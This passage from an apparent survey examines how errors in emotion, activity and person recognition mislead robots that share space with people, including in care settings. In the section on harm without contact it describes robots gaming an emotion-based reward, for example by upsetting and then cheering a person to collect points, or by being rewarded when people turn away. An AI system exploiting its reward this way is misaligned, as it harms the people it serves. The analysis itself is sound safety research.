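The robot learns to move fast, which frightens three times as many people. Its measured reward goes up as it does so.

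False alarms during slow handovers caused this reversal, not the missed fear. If the false-alarm rate were 2% at both speeds, slow handovers would earn 0.844 and the robot would choose correctly. Fast handovers earn more once the rate for slow ones passes about 15%. Such a difference is plausible because a slow handover gives the camera more time to record a bored or concentrating face, and each extra image is another chance for a false alarm. To find the problem, a developer would need the false-alarm rate for each of the robot's actions, because an overall accuracy figure would hide the difference.

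A short trial probably wouldn't reveal the error either. With perfect labels, it would take about 30 handovers at each speed to distinguish the difference in reward from chance, compared with about 640 with the faulty labels. A preference learned in half an hour would therefore be mostly luck, while a robot that kept learning for months would settle on the wrong speed.

The Montclair design is more vulnerable to recognition errors than this example, because the same recogniser supplies both the state and the reward. Suppose a person is frightened, but the software outputs "neutral" both before and after a handover at default speed. The robot raises the value of default speed in its "neutral" row, leaves the "fear" row untouched, and has no data that would reveal the mistake.

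An error of this kind occurred when the Montclair group tested an earlier recogniser on an arm that was deliberately made to hand over tools late or fetch the wrong ones. One participant laughed in frustration at the delays, and the software labelled him happy. It used the voice only when the face looked neutral, so an irritated tone would not have changed the label. This arm was not learning from the labels, but one that was would have been rewarded for the delay.

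The group reported that the recogniser was 88% accurate with prompt help, 81% with delays and 90% with wrong tools. They counted a label as correct if it was one of the emotions they expected the situation to cause. "Neutral" was among the expected emotions for both prompt help and delays, so a program that always output "neutral" would presumably have scored 100% in those two situations.

### How often are the labels right?

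According to *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), emotion recognisers reach up to 96.8% accuracy on standard tests, but they are trained to recognise extreme, textbook expressions that people rarely make in everyday life. *A Visual Information-based Bidirectional Emotion Interaction Interface*, by Murphy, Parron and colleagues, describes a predecessor of the birdhouse robot and reports an emotion recognition accuracy of 99.65%. A footnote attributes that figure to Facenet512, a network that identifies whose face is in a picture, so it probably has nothing to do with emotion. The robot's camera also could not read people's expressions when they turned away, as people do when they work.

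Researchers often describe tests outside the laboratory as "in the wild". *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) explains that this category includes pictures and videos collected from the internet, which are more varied than studio portraits but rarely show someone working next to a robot. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) tested five freely available recognisers on about 4,000 such photographs, mostly of adults. The recognisers chose the correct label from eight options for 44% to 68% of the photographs, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

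The same programs did much worse on video of children reacting spontaneously, which is the kind of footage a robot's camera records. On one collection of clips with six possible labels, they scored between 30% and 42%, while always answering "happy" would have scored 34%. Most frames in such a clip show a neutral or changing face, and speech moves the mouth more than the emotion does.

#### With robots

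Measurements from encounters with robots are scarce and hard to interpret. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) describes a study in which 35 people talked to a robot and to a human. In one published comparison, emotion-recognition software detected "happy" 98% of the time with the robot, while about 30% of its labels with the human were "neutral" or "surprised". People may have enjoyed talking to the robot or smiled out of politeness, or the software may have mistaken talking for smiling. Whatever the reason, a label that hardly varies is useless as a reward, because almost every action earns the same score.

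Other researchers use people's faces to detect a robot's mistakes. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026), a competition for software that does this, supplied two sets of webcam recordings. In one, 45 people watched videos of robots and humans failing at tasks. In the other, 29 people watched videos that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether it would be good. The lighting and camera angles were realistic, but the viewers were at home with no robot present. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) points out that people's attention and gaze shift differently around robots in public places than in laboratories, so software that works on these recordings may not work in a shopping centre or a care home.

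#### Older people and children

The best evidence on age comes from *Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026), which tested five recognisers on 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults posing six expressions. All five were less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. Human raters were also less accurate on the older faces, but by only 8.6 points.

Errors on some individual expressions were much larger than the averages suggest. Two of the programs were trained on AffectNet, a large collection of internet photographs. They recognised over 90% of young neutral faces but only about 31% of older ones, and they labelled 62% of the older neutral faces "sad" or "angry". The three programs trained on a different collection, RAF-DB, were 37 points less accurate on older fearful faces than on young ones, while human raters were only 2 points less accurate.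 A care robot could therefore mistake resting residents for distressed ones or miss residents' fear, depending on which photographs its developers used.

The RAF-DB programs' confidence scores were also less reliable for older faces. For one program, confidence and accuracy differed by 33 points on average. Designers who set a confidence threshold using young volunteers would get a different balance of misses and false alarms with older users. Two programs also stopped recognising happiness entirely when Wang left a wider margin around each face, so a recogniser could fail if a robot's own face detector crops faces more loosely.

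Earlier work also found more errors for older people. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025) reviews a 2021 test of four commercial systems in which the labels "angry" and "neutral" were correct less often for older people. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) also found the largest problems with neutral, sad and angry faces, and reduced them with fairly simple changes to training, such as giving more weight to some age groups.

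Programs misread children's fear in a different way. On a set of 1,192 photographs of children aged two to eight, the five programs tested by Hallmen and colleagues labelled fearful faces "surprise" 56% of the time and "fear" only 38%. They tended to treat an open mouth as a sign of surprise. If the arm that slows only for "fear" had these error rates, it would move at full speed near a frightened child about 62% of the time.

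Both studies suggest that a small amount of retraining can help. A neural network first converts a face into numerical features, and its final layer converts these into a label. Wang kept the features and retrained only the final layer on photographs of 36 older people, which reduced the age gap to about four points or less. Hallmen and colleagues got most of the possible improvement with photographs of 10 to 25 children. But accuracy hardly improved on photographs of children from other collections, and for some programs it fell. A care home would therefore need labelled pictures of its own residents, taken with the robot's own camera.

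#### Dementia, culture and skin tone

Neither of these studies measured accuracy for people with dementia, although many companion robots are meant for them. Wang's photographs show people who could pose an expression on request, which someone with advanced dementia may not be able to do. Hallmen and colleagues leave clinical groups and cross-cultural settings to future work. Developers can't take even a rough error rate for people with dementia from these studies, and the figures for healthy older adults probably overstate accuracy for this group.

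The results on race and skin tone conflict. Hallmen and colleagues found almost equal accuracy for Black and White children (60% and 61%) and lower accuracy for South Asian children (53%), but only ten children were South Asian. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) measured bias by age, gender and race, and found the highest scores for race and the lowest for age, even in programs with high overall accuracy. The two studies used different photographs and measures, so neither result disproves the other.

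The effect of skin tone is difficult to measure. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) describes a test that sorts faces into three groups by skin tone and checks whether programs assign different emotions to each group. The test can reveal a pattern in the labels, but researchers would also need to know which expressions the people in each group were making to show that the pattern consists of errors.

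### Do faces reveal emotions?

In most of these tests, a label counts as correct if it matches the expression someone posed or the one human raters chose. Psychologists disagree about how well either reflects what a person feels.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued in a 2019 review that facial movements are a poor guide to emotion. Angry people often do not scowl, and people scowl for other reasons, such as concentration or a bad joke. The link between facial movements and emotion also varies between cultures and situations. If they are right, a program could identify every scowl and still be wrong about anger most of the time.

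A robot that detects scowls perfectly can still misjudge anger. Suppose a worker is angry 5% of the time, and scowls during 30% of the angry moments and 5% of the others. The worker then scowls 6.25% of the time, but is both scowling and angry only 1.5% of the time. A robot that treats every scowl as anger is right about 24% of scowls and misses 70% of the angry moments.

Defenders of the link, including Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen, reply that critics have concentrated on a few stereotyped faces. They argue that real expressions combine the face with the voice, posture and movement, and express many more than six emotions. In 2021, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues reported that in millions of online videos from 144 countries, sixteen types of facial expression tended to occur in similar contexts around the world, such as sports or weddings. This is good evidence against the idea that expressions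 are arbitrary. But software labelled the expressions, and the context doesn't establish what people felt, since someone can be miserable at a wedding.

Both sides could be right about their own evidence. An association can hold across millions of videos and still be too weak to determine what one person feels at one moment, which is what a robot next to a worker has to estimate. The defenders' point about voice and posture suggests that robots should use more than the face. The Montclair robot does, though its earlier rule for combining signals let a smile override everything else.

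One way around the dispute is to stop naming emotions. Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023), in *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, note that faces also move for reasons other than emotion, such as yawning, sneezing or adjusting to bright light. They advise designers to look for correlations between these signals and events, such as a robot's error, without interpreting the signals. A developer can check a prediction that someone is about to pull their hand away against what the person then does, but can't check a prediction that the person is afraid in the same way. The correlation may still not hold when the robot changes its behaviour or meets people unlike those in the training data.

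### Harm without contact

European law restricts emotion recognition at work, but much of the interest in the technology is in using it for care. Wang notes that an older person in a care home is usually the subject of such a system rather than its operator, and is therefore less able to notice a mistake, object to it or opt out.

Missed distress is worse when staff rely on the robot to call them, because they may check on residents less often. False alarms can also leave distress unnoticed. Suppose a resident is in distress at 5% of the robot's checks and has a neutral face at the other 95%. If the software detects 80% of the distress but reads 62% of the neutral faces as sad or angry, as Wang found with posed photographs, only about 6% of its alarms are real, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

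*Wrong reassurance* occurs when a robot responds warmly to an emotion the person does not have. If the simulated dementia companion mistakes a calm but forgetful person for an angry one, it will offer encouragement instead of the instruction that would probably have helped.

The robot described by Murphy and colleagues had an animated face on a screen that responded to the emotion the robot recognised in the worker. It smiled comfortingly at a worker who was upset about a delay the robot had caused, and it showed a fearful face when it recognised anger or fear. If such a robot mislabelled a calm person as angry or afraid, it could show them a fearful face, which might alarm a person with dementia. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, argue that people attribute understanding and social competence to robots that look human, whether or not the robots have them. A resident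 may therefore take a humanoid's reassurance more seriously than the same words on a screen.

A third harm can arise when a robot learns to provoke the expression that it measures. If smiles earn reward, the robot is rewarded even for making people smile out of embarrassment or politeness. If the software treats a missing face as neutral, and neutral earns reward, the robot is also rewarded when people turn away from it. A robot that approaches from behind, as the humanoid in Macau did, would not see a frightened face.

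Rewarding improvement can be worse. Suppose a companion robot earns 1 point whenever a person's label changes from "sad" to "happy" and loses nothing when it changes back. It can collect points indefinitely by upsetting the person and cheering them up again. Subtracting a point for each change from "happy" to "sad" cancels this gain, as long as the software detects both changes equally well. If it misses half of the changes to "sad", each cycle still earns half a point on average.

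None of the robots described here has done this, but most of them trained too briefly to learn it. The risk comes from how reinforcement learning works, and it grows the longer a robot learns from the same person. Designers can reduce it by freezing the policy before deployment, or by also using evidence that is harder for the robot to manipulate, such as volunteered ratings, observations by care staff, and whether the person chooses to spend time with the robot.

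## What goes wrong when a robot misreads what a person is doing?

Developers can check a robot's estimate of what someone is doing more easily than its estimate of what they feel, because a recording later shows whether a worker handed over a screwdriver or put it down. But the robot has to act during the movement, and in the first moments, offering the robot a tool can look identical to reaching past it for another one.

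### Why the estimate comes late

Activity recognition often starts from the output of body-pose software. A neural network takes the last second or two of joint coordinates and scores each activity on a fixed list. If a worker does something that is not on the list, the network assigns the nearest label, unless the designers included one for "none of these". Gesture recognition works the same way for movements intended as signals, such as a raised hand. Intention recognition estimates what the person will do next, or which larger goal the current movement serves.

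A worker who moves a hand towards a robot may be offering it a part or reaching past it. If each image fits the true explanation 1.2 times as well as the false one, and offers and reaches are equally common, the software needs eight images to be 80% sure which it is seeing and 17 to be 95% sure. At 25 images a second, that is 0.32 s and 0.68 s. If only one such movement in ten is an offer, the software needs 29 images, or 1.16 s, to recognise a real offer with 95% certainty, and by then the hand has probably arrived. Real software needs longer, because consecutive images are nearly the same and each adds little new evidence.

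Researchers test early recognition by showing the software only the first part of an action. *Foundation Model for Skeleton-Based Human Action Understanding* (2025) reports that a few actions, such as putting on a jacket, are predictable from the first 10%, while most need about half. *Pose-Anchored Optical Flow for Low-Latency Human Action Anticipation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) gives three recognisers the motion of pixels around each joint as additional input. They then needed 50% to 80% of an action to match the accuracy they had previously reached with all of it.

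These percentages are hard to use on a working robot, which cannot calculate how much of an action it has seen until the action ends. *SASI* (2026) describes separate versions of a recogniser for the first 25%, 50% and 75% of an action, and a live system would have to guess which version to use.

The assembly robot in *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) starts to move when the person has completed 60% to 80% of a motion. For a one-second reach, this leaves 0.2 to 0.4 s before the reach ends, which is less than the delay of the slowest camera software that Bricher and Müller measured.

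Live use also brings errors that don't appear in tests on pre-cut clips. *A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports 94.64% accuracy on recordings of eight people performing 15 actions, mostly kinds of touch such as tapping and pushing. In live use, the system classified 85.97% of action segments correctly, split 5.58% into pieces, missed 4.42% and started late on 3.04%. With only one of its two kinds of sensor, it got 74% or 76% right, depending on the sensor.

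### Reaching mistaken for offering

A robot that takes objects from people has to tell an offer from every other movement of a hand that holds something. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-D Video Generation for Improving Human-to-Robot Object Handover Prediction*, tested a robot arm with a camera at its base, pointed up at a person about two metres away. The software computes

score = σ(1.0 × gaze + 2.5 × speed)

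where gaze is a confidence from 0 to 1 based on where the person is looking, speed is how fast the object approaches in metres per second, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The arm reaches out once the score passes 0.8.

The arm responded correctly to 54 of 60 real offers. In 30 trials with unrelated movements, it reached out by mistake twice, compared with 25 times when the team switched the score off. This is a large improvement, but with only 30 trials, the true rate of mistaken reaches could be as high as 22%.

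If σ is the standard logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the formula shows how fast an object must approach to set off the arm. The last column gives the false-alarm rates that Sun and colleagues measured on recordings.

| Threshold | Speed needed if the person is clearly looking | Speed needed if the person is not looking | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | 0.16 m/s | 72.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.15 m/s | 0.55 m/s | 13.6% |
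| 0.9 | 0.48 m/s | 0.88 m/s | 9.8% |

At 0.9, the arm often missed offers, presumably because people don't hand things over that fast. At 0.8, a worker who swung a tool past the robot at 0.6 m/s could start the arm even without looking at it.

Sun and colleagues' system also uses the highest score so far, instead of the current one, so that the arm doesn't hesitate when the person briefly glances away. But this means a single misread image is enough to start the arm. If 1% of images gave a false high score at random, the chance of a false start within ten seconds would be 92%. And when someone begins to offer an object and then pulls it back, the score stays high, so it doesn't signal the arm to stop. Lee and colleagues' arm, which had two thresholds, could reverse a decision in either direction.

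In their training data, Sun and colleagues labelled a movement as an offer if the person looked towards the handover, and counted tool passes without such a look as negative examples. Under these labels, a mechanic who holds out a wrench while watching the engine is not offering it. This mistake would not show up in the accuracy figures.

Explicit signals help, but they can also be ambiguous. In *Intent-Handover* (2025), 30 people told a robot what they needed in ordinary language. The robot identified the right object in 132 of 150 trials, and most of the errors occurred when several objects fitted the request. *TATIC* (2026) describes a robot that interprets pushes on its arm. It often confused the commands "guide" and "yield" because people give both by pushing sideways. If "yield" means what its name suggests, the robot will sometimes follow a push as steering when the person wanted the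 arm out of their way.

### A pause mistaken for the end

People pause in the middle of a task to look at a part, answer a colleague or find a better grip. A robot that mistakes the pause for the end of the step may bring the next part while the person's hands are still in the way.

The same mistake can come from the recogniser. Suppose a worker has four screws to tighten and the software records the second tightening as two. The robot counts four screws after the third, and moves in with the cover plate while the worker is starting on the last one. Each label was correct, since the worker was tightening a screw whenever the software detected it.

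*Robust Assembly State Reasoning from Action Recognition for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2026) compared five ways to track an assembly from such labels, using two datasets and both artificial and real recognition errors. Neural networks and hidden Markov models, which infer an unseen state from a series of noisy observations, did well when people performed the task in a consistent way. Simpler logical rules could be more robust when people varied how they worked. For repeated actions such as tightening the four screws, modelling how long an action normally takes was important unless another sensor could confirm that the action was finished. A method that models a tightening as lasting five seconds won't count two two-second fragments as two screws, but it could still make mistakes when a worker is unusually slow.

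The end of a handover is also unclear to people. In *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026), 76% of participants were unsure when the robot would let go of the object, because it had no explicit rule for release and gave no signal. A robot handing over a full cup spills it if it lets go too early, and pulls against the person if it lets go too late.

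### A changed goal

Many methods for estimating intention assume that a person keeps the same goal until the task is done. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption for a robot that helps someone cook one of 30 recipes. The person may switch recipes halfway through without telling the robot.

The robot keeps several lists of past actions that may still matter and adds each new action to all of them. It then checks each list for a known recipe that could contain all its actions. If no list fits any recipe, the robot concludes that the goal has changed. It drops the most specialised past actions first, because an action that many recipes share, such as fetching yogurt, is more likely to be useful for the new dish. To find out what that dish is, the robot prefers steps that many of the remaining recipes need, leaving the person to do the steps that distinguish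 the recipes.

A robot cannot detect that a person has changed goals until the person does something that doesn't fit the old goal. If someone chopping vegetables switches from making salad to making stew, the chopping gives no sign of the change, so better cameras would not help. Ghose and colleagues count the extra steps that such misunderstandings cause, but not the hazards. These misunderstandings could also injure someone. For example, if a person gives up on making a smoothie, the robot could still start the blender while their hand is in the jug.

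In simulation, the team tested all 870 combinations of a first and a second recipe, three times each. When the simulated person switched recipes, the method settled on the correct one sooner than the alternatives, including an earlier method that also allows for changing goals but uses only a short history of actions. The real-world evidence is one demonstration in which a researcher switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the switch when the researcher put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender.

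These tests left out most perception errors. The robot had a perfect record of every action, and in the cooking experiments on the physical robot, the person said each action aloud. The person and robot took turns, and neither could pause. The test closest to a recognition error used a simulated person who made a mistake at 10% of steps, which means at least one mistake in about 77% of sessions if the person takes 14 steps. The method still did better than the earlier one, but the robot's record of the kitchen stays correct after a human mistake, whereas a recognition error makes it wrong.

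Planning each action took the robot two to five seconds on a powerful graphics card. That is fast enough for deciding what to fetch, but too slow for keeping its arm away from a person's hand.

### What is information about the person worth?

HARP-Bench, the simulated benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, most clearly measures how much worse a robot performs when it has no information about what a person is doing. It has 37 tasks in four groups. In *cueing* tasks, the person's behaviour, such as holding out a knife, indicates what the robot should do. In *contribution* tasks, the person does part of the job. In *interruption* tasks, the person picks up an object the robot needs, inspects it and puts it back. In *co-presence* tasks, the person works on something unrelated nearby. Each controller attempted every task 100 times, and any collision with the person counted as a failure.

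The benchmark's two hand-programmed controllers, called experts, both receive the exact positions of all objects and use the same grasps and motion planner. Only one also receives the person's pose, when each of the person's actions starts and ends, and what the robot should do next as a result. The difference in their success rates therefore reflects the value of this extra information rather than skill at handling objects. The table gives the share of successful episodes for both experts and for π₀, the best of the learned policies.

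| Person's activity | Expert with information about the person | Expert without it | π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Contribution | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Interruption | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Co-presence | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| All tasks | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The information mattered a great deal when the person picked up something the robot wanted, but made almost no difference when the person was merely nearby. Collisions followed the same pattern. The uninformed expert hit the person in 29.9% of all episodes, but it failed for any reason in only 3% of co-presence episodes. It must therefore have hit the person in about 40% of episodes in the other three groups, presumably because it reached for objects in the person's hands. In this benchmark, most of the danger came from not registering what the person was doing with the objects, and very little came from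 sharing a space with the person.

A controller that trusts a real recogniser, which is sometimes wrong, could do worse than one that has learned to manage without.

#### The learned policies

All four learned policies came from imitation learning, not reinforcement learning. They were trained on 11,100 demonstrations, 300 for each task. ACT and Diffusion Policy predict short sequences of movements, while π₀ and SmolVLA are vision-language-action models.

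| Controller | Success | Episodes with a collision | Average closest distance | Time within 10 cm of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with information | 0.99 | 0.000 | 15.8 cm | 5.7% |
| Expert without information | 0.48 | 0.299 | 12.6 cm | 9.4% |
| π₀ | 0.19 | 0.207 | 9.5 cm | 8.8% |
| ACT | 0.10 | 0.102 | 13.3 cm | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.09 | 0.174 | 12.0 cm | 9.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.06 | 0.214 | 10.4 cm | 9.3% |

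π₀, the most successful of the four policies, had twice as many collisions as ACT, the safest, which still hit the person in one episode out of ten. ACT may have had fewer collisions because it often failed to grasp objects, which left fewer chances to collide with someone who wanted the same object, rather than because it took more account of people. Consistent with this, the uninformed expert, which was far more skilful than any of the four, had the most collisions.

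Few of the failures are clear misreadings of a person's intention, such as choosing the wrong object or ignoring a cue. Failed grasps and failed recoveries account for 60% to 66% of them, and collisions for another 22% to 27%. Some of the failed grasps and recoveries happened because the policy could not cope after the person had moved something. But ACT also failed often with nobody there. When Zhou and colleagues trained it separately on each of 25 tasks without a person, it succeeded in 42% of episodes. With people present, those policies succeeded in 10% of episodes, and policies trained on demonstrations that included people succeeded in 15%.

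A small test on a real robot arm, which had to put objects into a bin, gave similar results. The policy succeeded in 40% of 30 trials when it worked alone, in 13% when a person helped and in none when a person interrupted. Training on simulated demonstrations with people raised the success rate with a person helping to 33%, a gain of six trials that could be due to chance. The policy still never succeeded when a person interrupted.

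HARP-Bench therefore can't show how a policy trained by reinforcement learning would respond to a person who interrupts. Such a policy could learn to wait if its training included interruptions and the reward favoured waiting, but it would still have to recognise that an interruption had begun.

### When the robot learns what a gesture means

A robot that learns the meaning of gestures by reinforcement may misread both the gesture and the person's reaction to its response. *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on how these errors combine, conducted at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Eight people directed a robot arm with hand gestures for left, right and forward, and later upward. The arm started without any definition of the gestures. An infrared sensor turned each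 gesture into four numbers describing the direction of the palm and how far the hand was closed.

The robot's reward depended on the participant's brain activity. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, the *error-related potential*, which electrodes on the scalp can pick up. The robot gained 1 point if the software detected no such response after its movement, and lost 0.25 points if it did.

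The learning method was a *contextual bandit*, the simplest form of reinforcement learning that takes the situation into account. Each episode consists of one situation, one action and one reward, so there are no later rewards to discount. For every possible movement a, the robot computes

estimated reward + α × uncertainty = θₐᵀx + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

and chooses the movement with the highest total. Here x is the recorded gesture, θₐ holds the weights learned for that movement, and Aₐ summarises the gestures after which the robot has already tried it. The uncertainty shrinks with each attempt, so the robot tries unfamiliar movements first and then settles on those that have earned the most.

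Suppose a participant signals left, but the sensor records "right" and the arm moves right. The participant sees a mistake, and the software correctly detects the brain's response to it. The robot then loses points for moving right after a "right" gesture, even though that pairing is correct. If the software misses the brain's response, the two errors cancel out, and the robot gains a point and learns the correct pairing.

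Gesture errors occurred in just under 6% of trials. Feedback errors were more common, at 23% when the robot started from scratch and 13% when it had first practised a few gestures with perfect feedback. The arm made the wrong movement in 32% of trials when it started from scratch and 13% when it had practised first. It learned successfully in every case except one, which involved a participant whose brain responses the software rarely detected.

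The robot learned despite so many errors because the feedback was right more often than wrong. Starting from nothing, the software missed 37% of the robot's mistakes and raised a false alarm after 14% of its correct movements. A wrong movement therefore earned 0.37 × 1 − 0.63 × 0.25 = 0.21 points on average, and a correct one 0.86 × 1 − 0.14 × 0.25 = 0.83. With this reward, the correct movement earns more on average as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%. This condition has to hold for each participant and each pair of movements separately, so the average error rates can mislead.

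Kim and colleagues concluded that feedback errors affect learning directly, while gesture errors matter only through their interaction with the feedback. Their main evidence is that, when the robot started from nothing, the number of missed mistakes had a correlation of 0.93 with the number of wrong movements. Part of that correlation is inevitable, since the software can only miss a mistake if the robot makes one. The correlation with the *rate* of missed mistakes, which avoids this problem, was 0.71, and it fell to 0.21 for robots that had practised. In the practised sessions, gesture errors had a correlation of 0.80 with wrong movements. The team recorded errors as they happened rather than adding them deliberately, so the experiment can't show whether one kind is more harmful than the other at the same rate. Participants also always did the practised sessions first, so they may have been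 tired by the time they did the others.

Later work has applied brain feedback to harder tasks. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes a seven-joint arm that learned to reach around obstacles. The brain signals sped up its learning, and the size of the gain depended on their weight in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticises reducing the signal to a yes or no, as the DFKI robot did, because this discards information about how likely an error is. It also notes that many of these systems need calibration for each user.

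### New people, new angles and hidden bodies

Calibrating for each user also matters in other kinds of recognition. *Why Personalization Matters* (2026) examines recognition from muscle and motion sensors worn during assembly work. It cites an earlier study that reported over 90% accuracy when training and testing on the same six people. The relevant figure for a factory with changing shifts is accuracy on new people, which a fairer test measures by leaving one person out of the training data and testing on that person. The recogniser did worse on this test, and adding a few samples from the new person improved its accuracy.

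Some newer datasets test on people who do not appear in the training data. *Recognizing Actions from Robotic View for Natural Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) uses recordings of 53 people for training and 27 others for testing. It also identifies two difficulties that recordings from a fixed, nearby camera tend to hide. From far away, small movements are hard to make out, and large movements of the whole body can mask the action itself.

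A change of viewpoint can halve a recogniser's accuracy. *UAV-OVO* (2026) tests recognisers on drone footage taken from steeper angles than in their training data. The accuracy of the strongest existing recogniser fell from 66.45% to 33.94%, and a method designed for the problem reached only 35.55%. Drones look down on people from much higher than most robots do, so the drop may not be the same size for robots. But a camera on a robot's wrist also changes angle constantly, and a humanoid sees a seated person from above.

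Recognition accuracy falls most when the person's body is hidden. The recogniser in *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* was right 87.86% of the time under normal conditions. Accuracy dropped by 4% in dim light and by 11% when something covered the person's face. It fell to 43.17% with the upper body hidden and to 30.00% with the whole body hidden. A recogniser without a "don't know" option still outputs labels when the whole body is hidden, although it has almost nothing to base them on, and a policy that receives only the label can't distinguish these labels from reliable ones.

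In a handover, the robot's view of the person's hand tends to get worse just as the hands come together. The robot in *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* could see the person's hand at the start of only 37 of 85 handovers, and often lost sight of it later. When the hand was visible at the start, its shape was usually a good guide to how the person would grip the object. A robot can plan the rest of the movement from that early view, but it will not detect a change of mind once the hand is out of sight.

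## What goes wrong when a robot misses a person or misreads the scene?

A robot can only adjust to people its software has detected. The software may miss someone, place them half a metre from where they are, or label them as furniture. Even if it locates everyone correctly, it may misjudge the surroundings, and the robot may then handle a cup of hot tea as if it were empty, swing a knife past someone's arm, or open a door when a child is playing behind it.

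### People whom detectors miss

Most measurements of missed people come from research on self-driving cars. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on street photographs of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. A detector draws a box around each person it finds, and designers discard every box whose confidence score is below a threshold. The table gives the share of pedestrians that each of four detectors missed.

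| Detector | No threshold | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

The confidence threshold for counting a box as a person can matter as much as the choice of detector. ALFNet missed 7% of people when every box counted and 61% at the strictest threshold. Counting every box isn't realistic for a robot, though, because the software has almost no confidence in some boxes, and many of those contain nobody.

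Hidden legs caused far more misses than hidden faces. At a threshold of 0.25, ALFNet's miss rate was 28.7 percentage points higher for people with a hidden left ankle than for people whose left ankle was visible. For a hidden left eye, the difference was only 4.5 points. For Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight detectors, the differences were 6.4 and 2.1 points. Whatever hides an ankle usually hides more of the leg too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the ankle. This is a problem for indoor robots because counters, beds and walking frames mostly hide people's legs. A camera mounted at head height may also cut off the legs of anyone standing close to it, which probably has a similar effect.

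The detectors also did worse on people with their legs straight and together, who are usually standing still, and on people seen from the side, who are often about to cross the vehicle's path.

Children are harder to detect than adults. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) summarises work on older detectors that also missed more children, as well as more people with darker skin, especially at night. One study found that gender had no effect, while others found that detectors missed women slightly more often.

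Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a finding that detectors are 2.8% less precise for darker-skinned people in low light. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, so this figure doesn't measure how many people the detectors missed.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues sorted people by the position of their legs and arms, the direction they faced and which joints were hidden, but not by whether they were sitting or lying down. A care robot will often meet people in wheelchairs and beds, and sometimes on the floor after a fall. It could miss them, since the detector that Bricher and Müller tested on an industrial arm failed completely on certain poses. The robot's developer can't take a miss rate for people in these positions from street photographs and would have to measure one.

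The street figures don't apply directly to standing people either. Many of the pedestrians were far from the camera and small in the image, while people near an indoor robot usually appear larger, which makes them easier to detect. The figures also describe detection in single images, but the risk to a person depends on how many images in a row the detector misses them in.

A robot can miss people because they are outside its cameras' view. *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a self-driving wheelchair with two forward-facing cameras that together cover up to 45° on each side of its heading. Those cameras cannot detect someone who walks up from behind, however good the software is.

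### Detected in the wrong place, or as the wrong thing

Standard tests of detectors are lenient about position. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, like most researchers, count a person as detected if the area shared by the software's box and the correct one is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width scores (1 − s)/(1 + s), so it passes when s is one third. For a person 50 cm wide, that is an error of 17 cm. A box that covers only the top half of someone's body passes too. And because the boxes are two-dimensional, the test does not measure distance from the camera.

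To locate a person in the room, a robot must combine the box with a distance measurement. The wheelchair's developers measured the combined error with a tape measure at known points and found it was usually within 10 cm and at most about 18 cm. They considered this accurate enough because their path planner surrounds each pedestrian with an ellipse that extends at least 50 cm from the centre in one direction and 40 cm in the other. That margin may be tight, because if someone's shoulders are 50 cm wide and lie along the shorter axis, the smallest ellipse leaves only 15 cm on each side, which is less than the largest error.

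Speed is harder to estimate than position. The wheelchair's software calculates it from consecutive positions, as many systems do. Suppose each position has a random error of 5 cm and the measurements are a tenth of a second apart. The two errors combine to about 7 cm, and dividing by 0.1 s gives an error of 0.7 m/s, half normal walking speed. Comparing positions a full second apart reduces the error to 0.07 m/s, but the result is the average speed over the past second, so the software is slow to detect that someone has started walking.

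A wrong label can be harmless if the robot treats everything as an obstacle. If the software mistakes a person for a pillar, the robot will still steer around them. The mistake becomes dangerous when the robot predicts movement, because it will not expect the person to step into its path. If the software instead mistakes furniture for people, the robot will keep too far away from it and may find no way through a room.

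### Navigation among pedestrians

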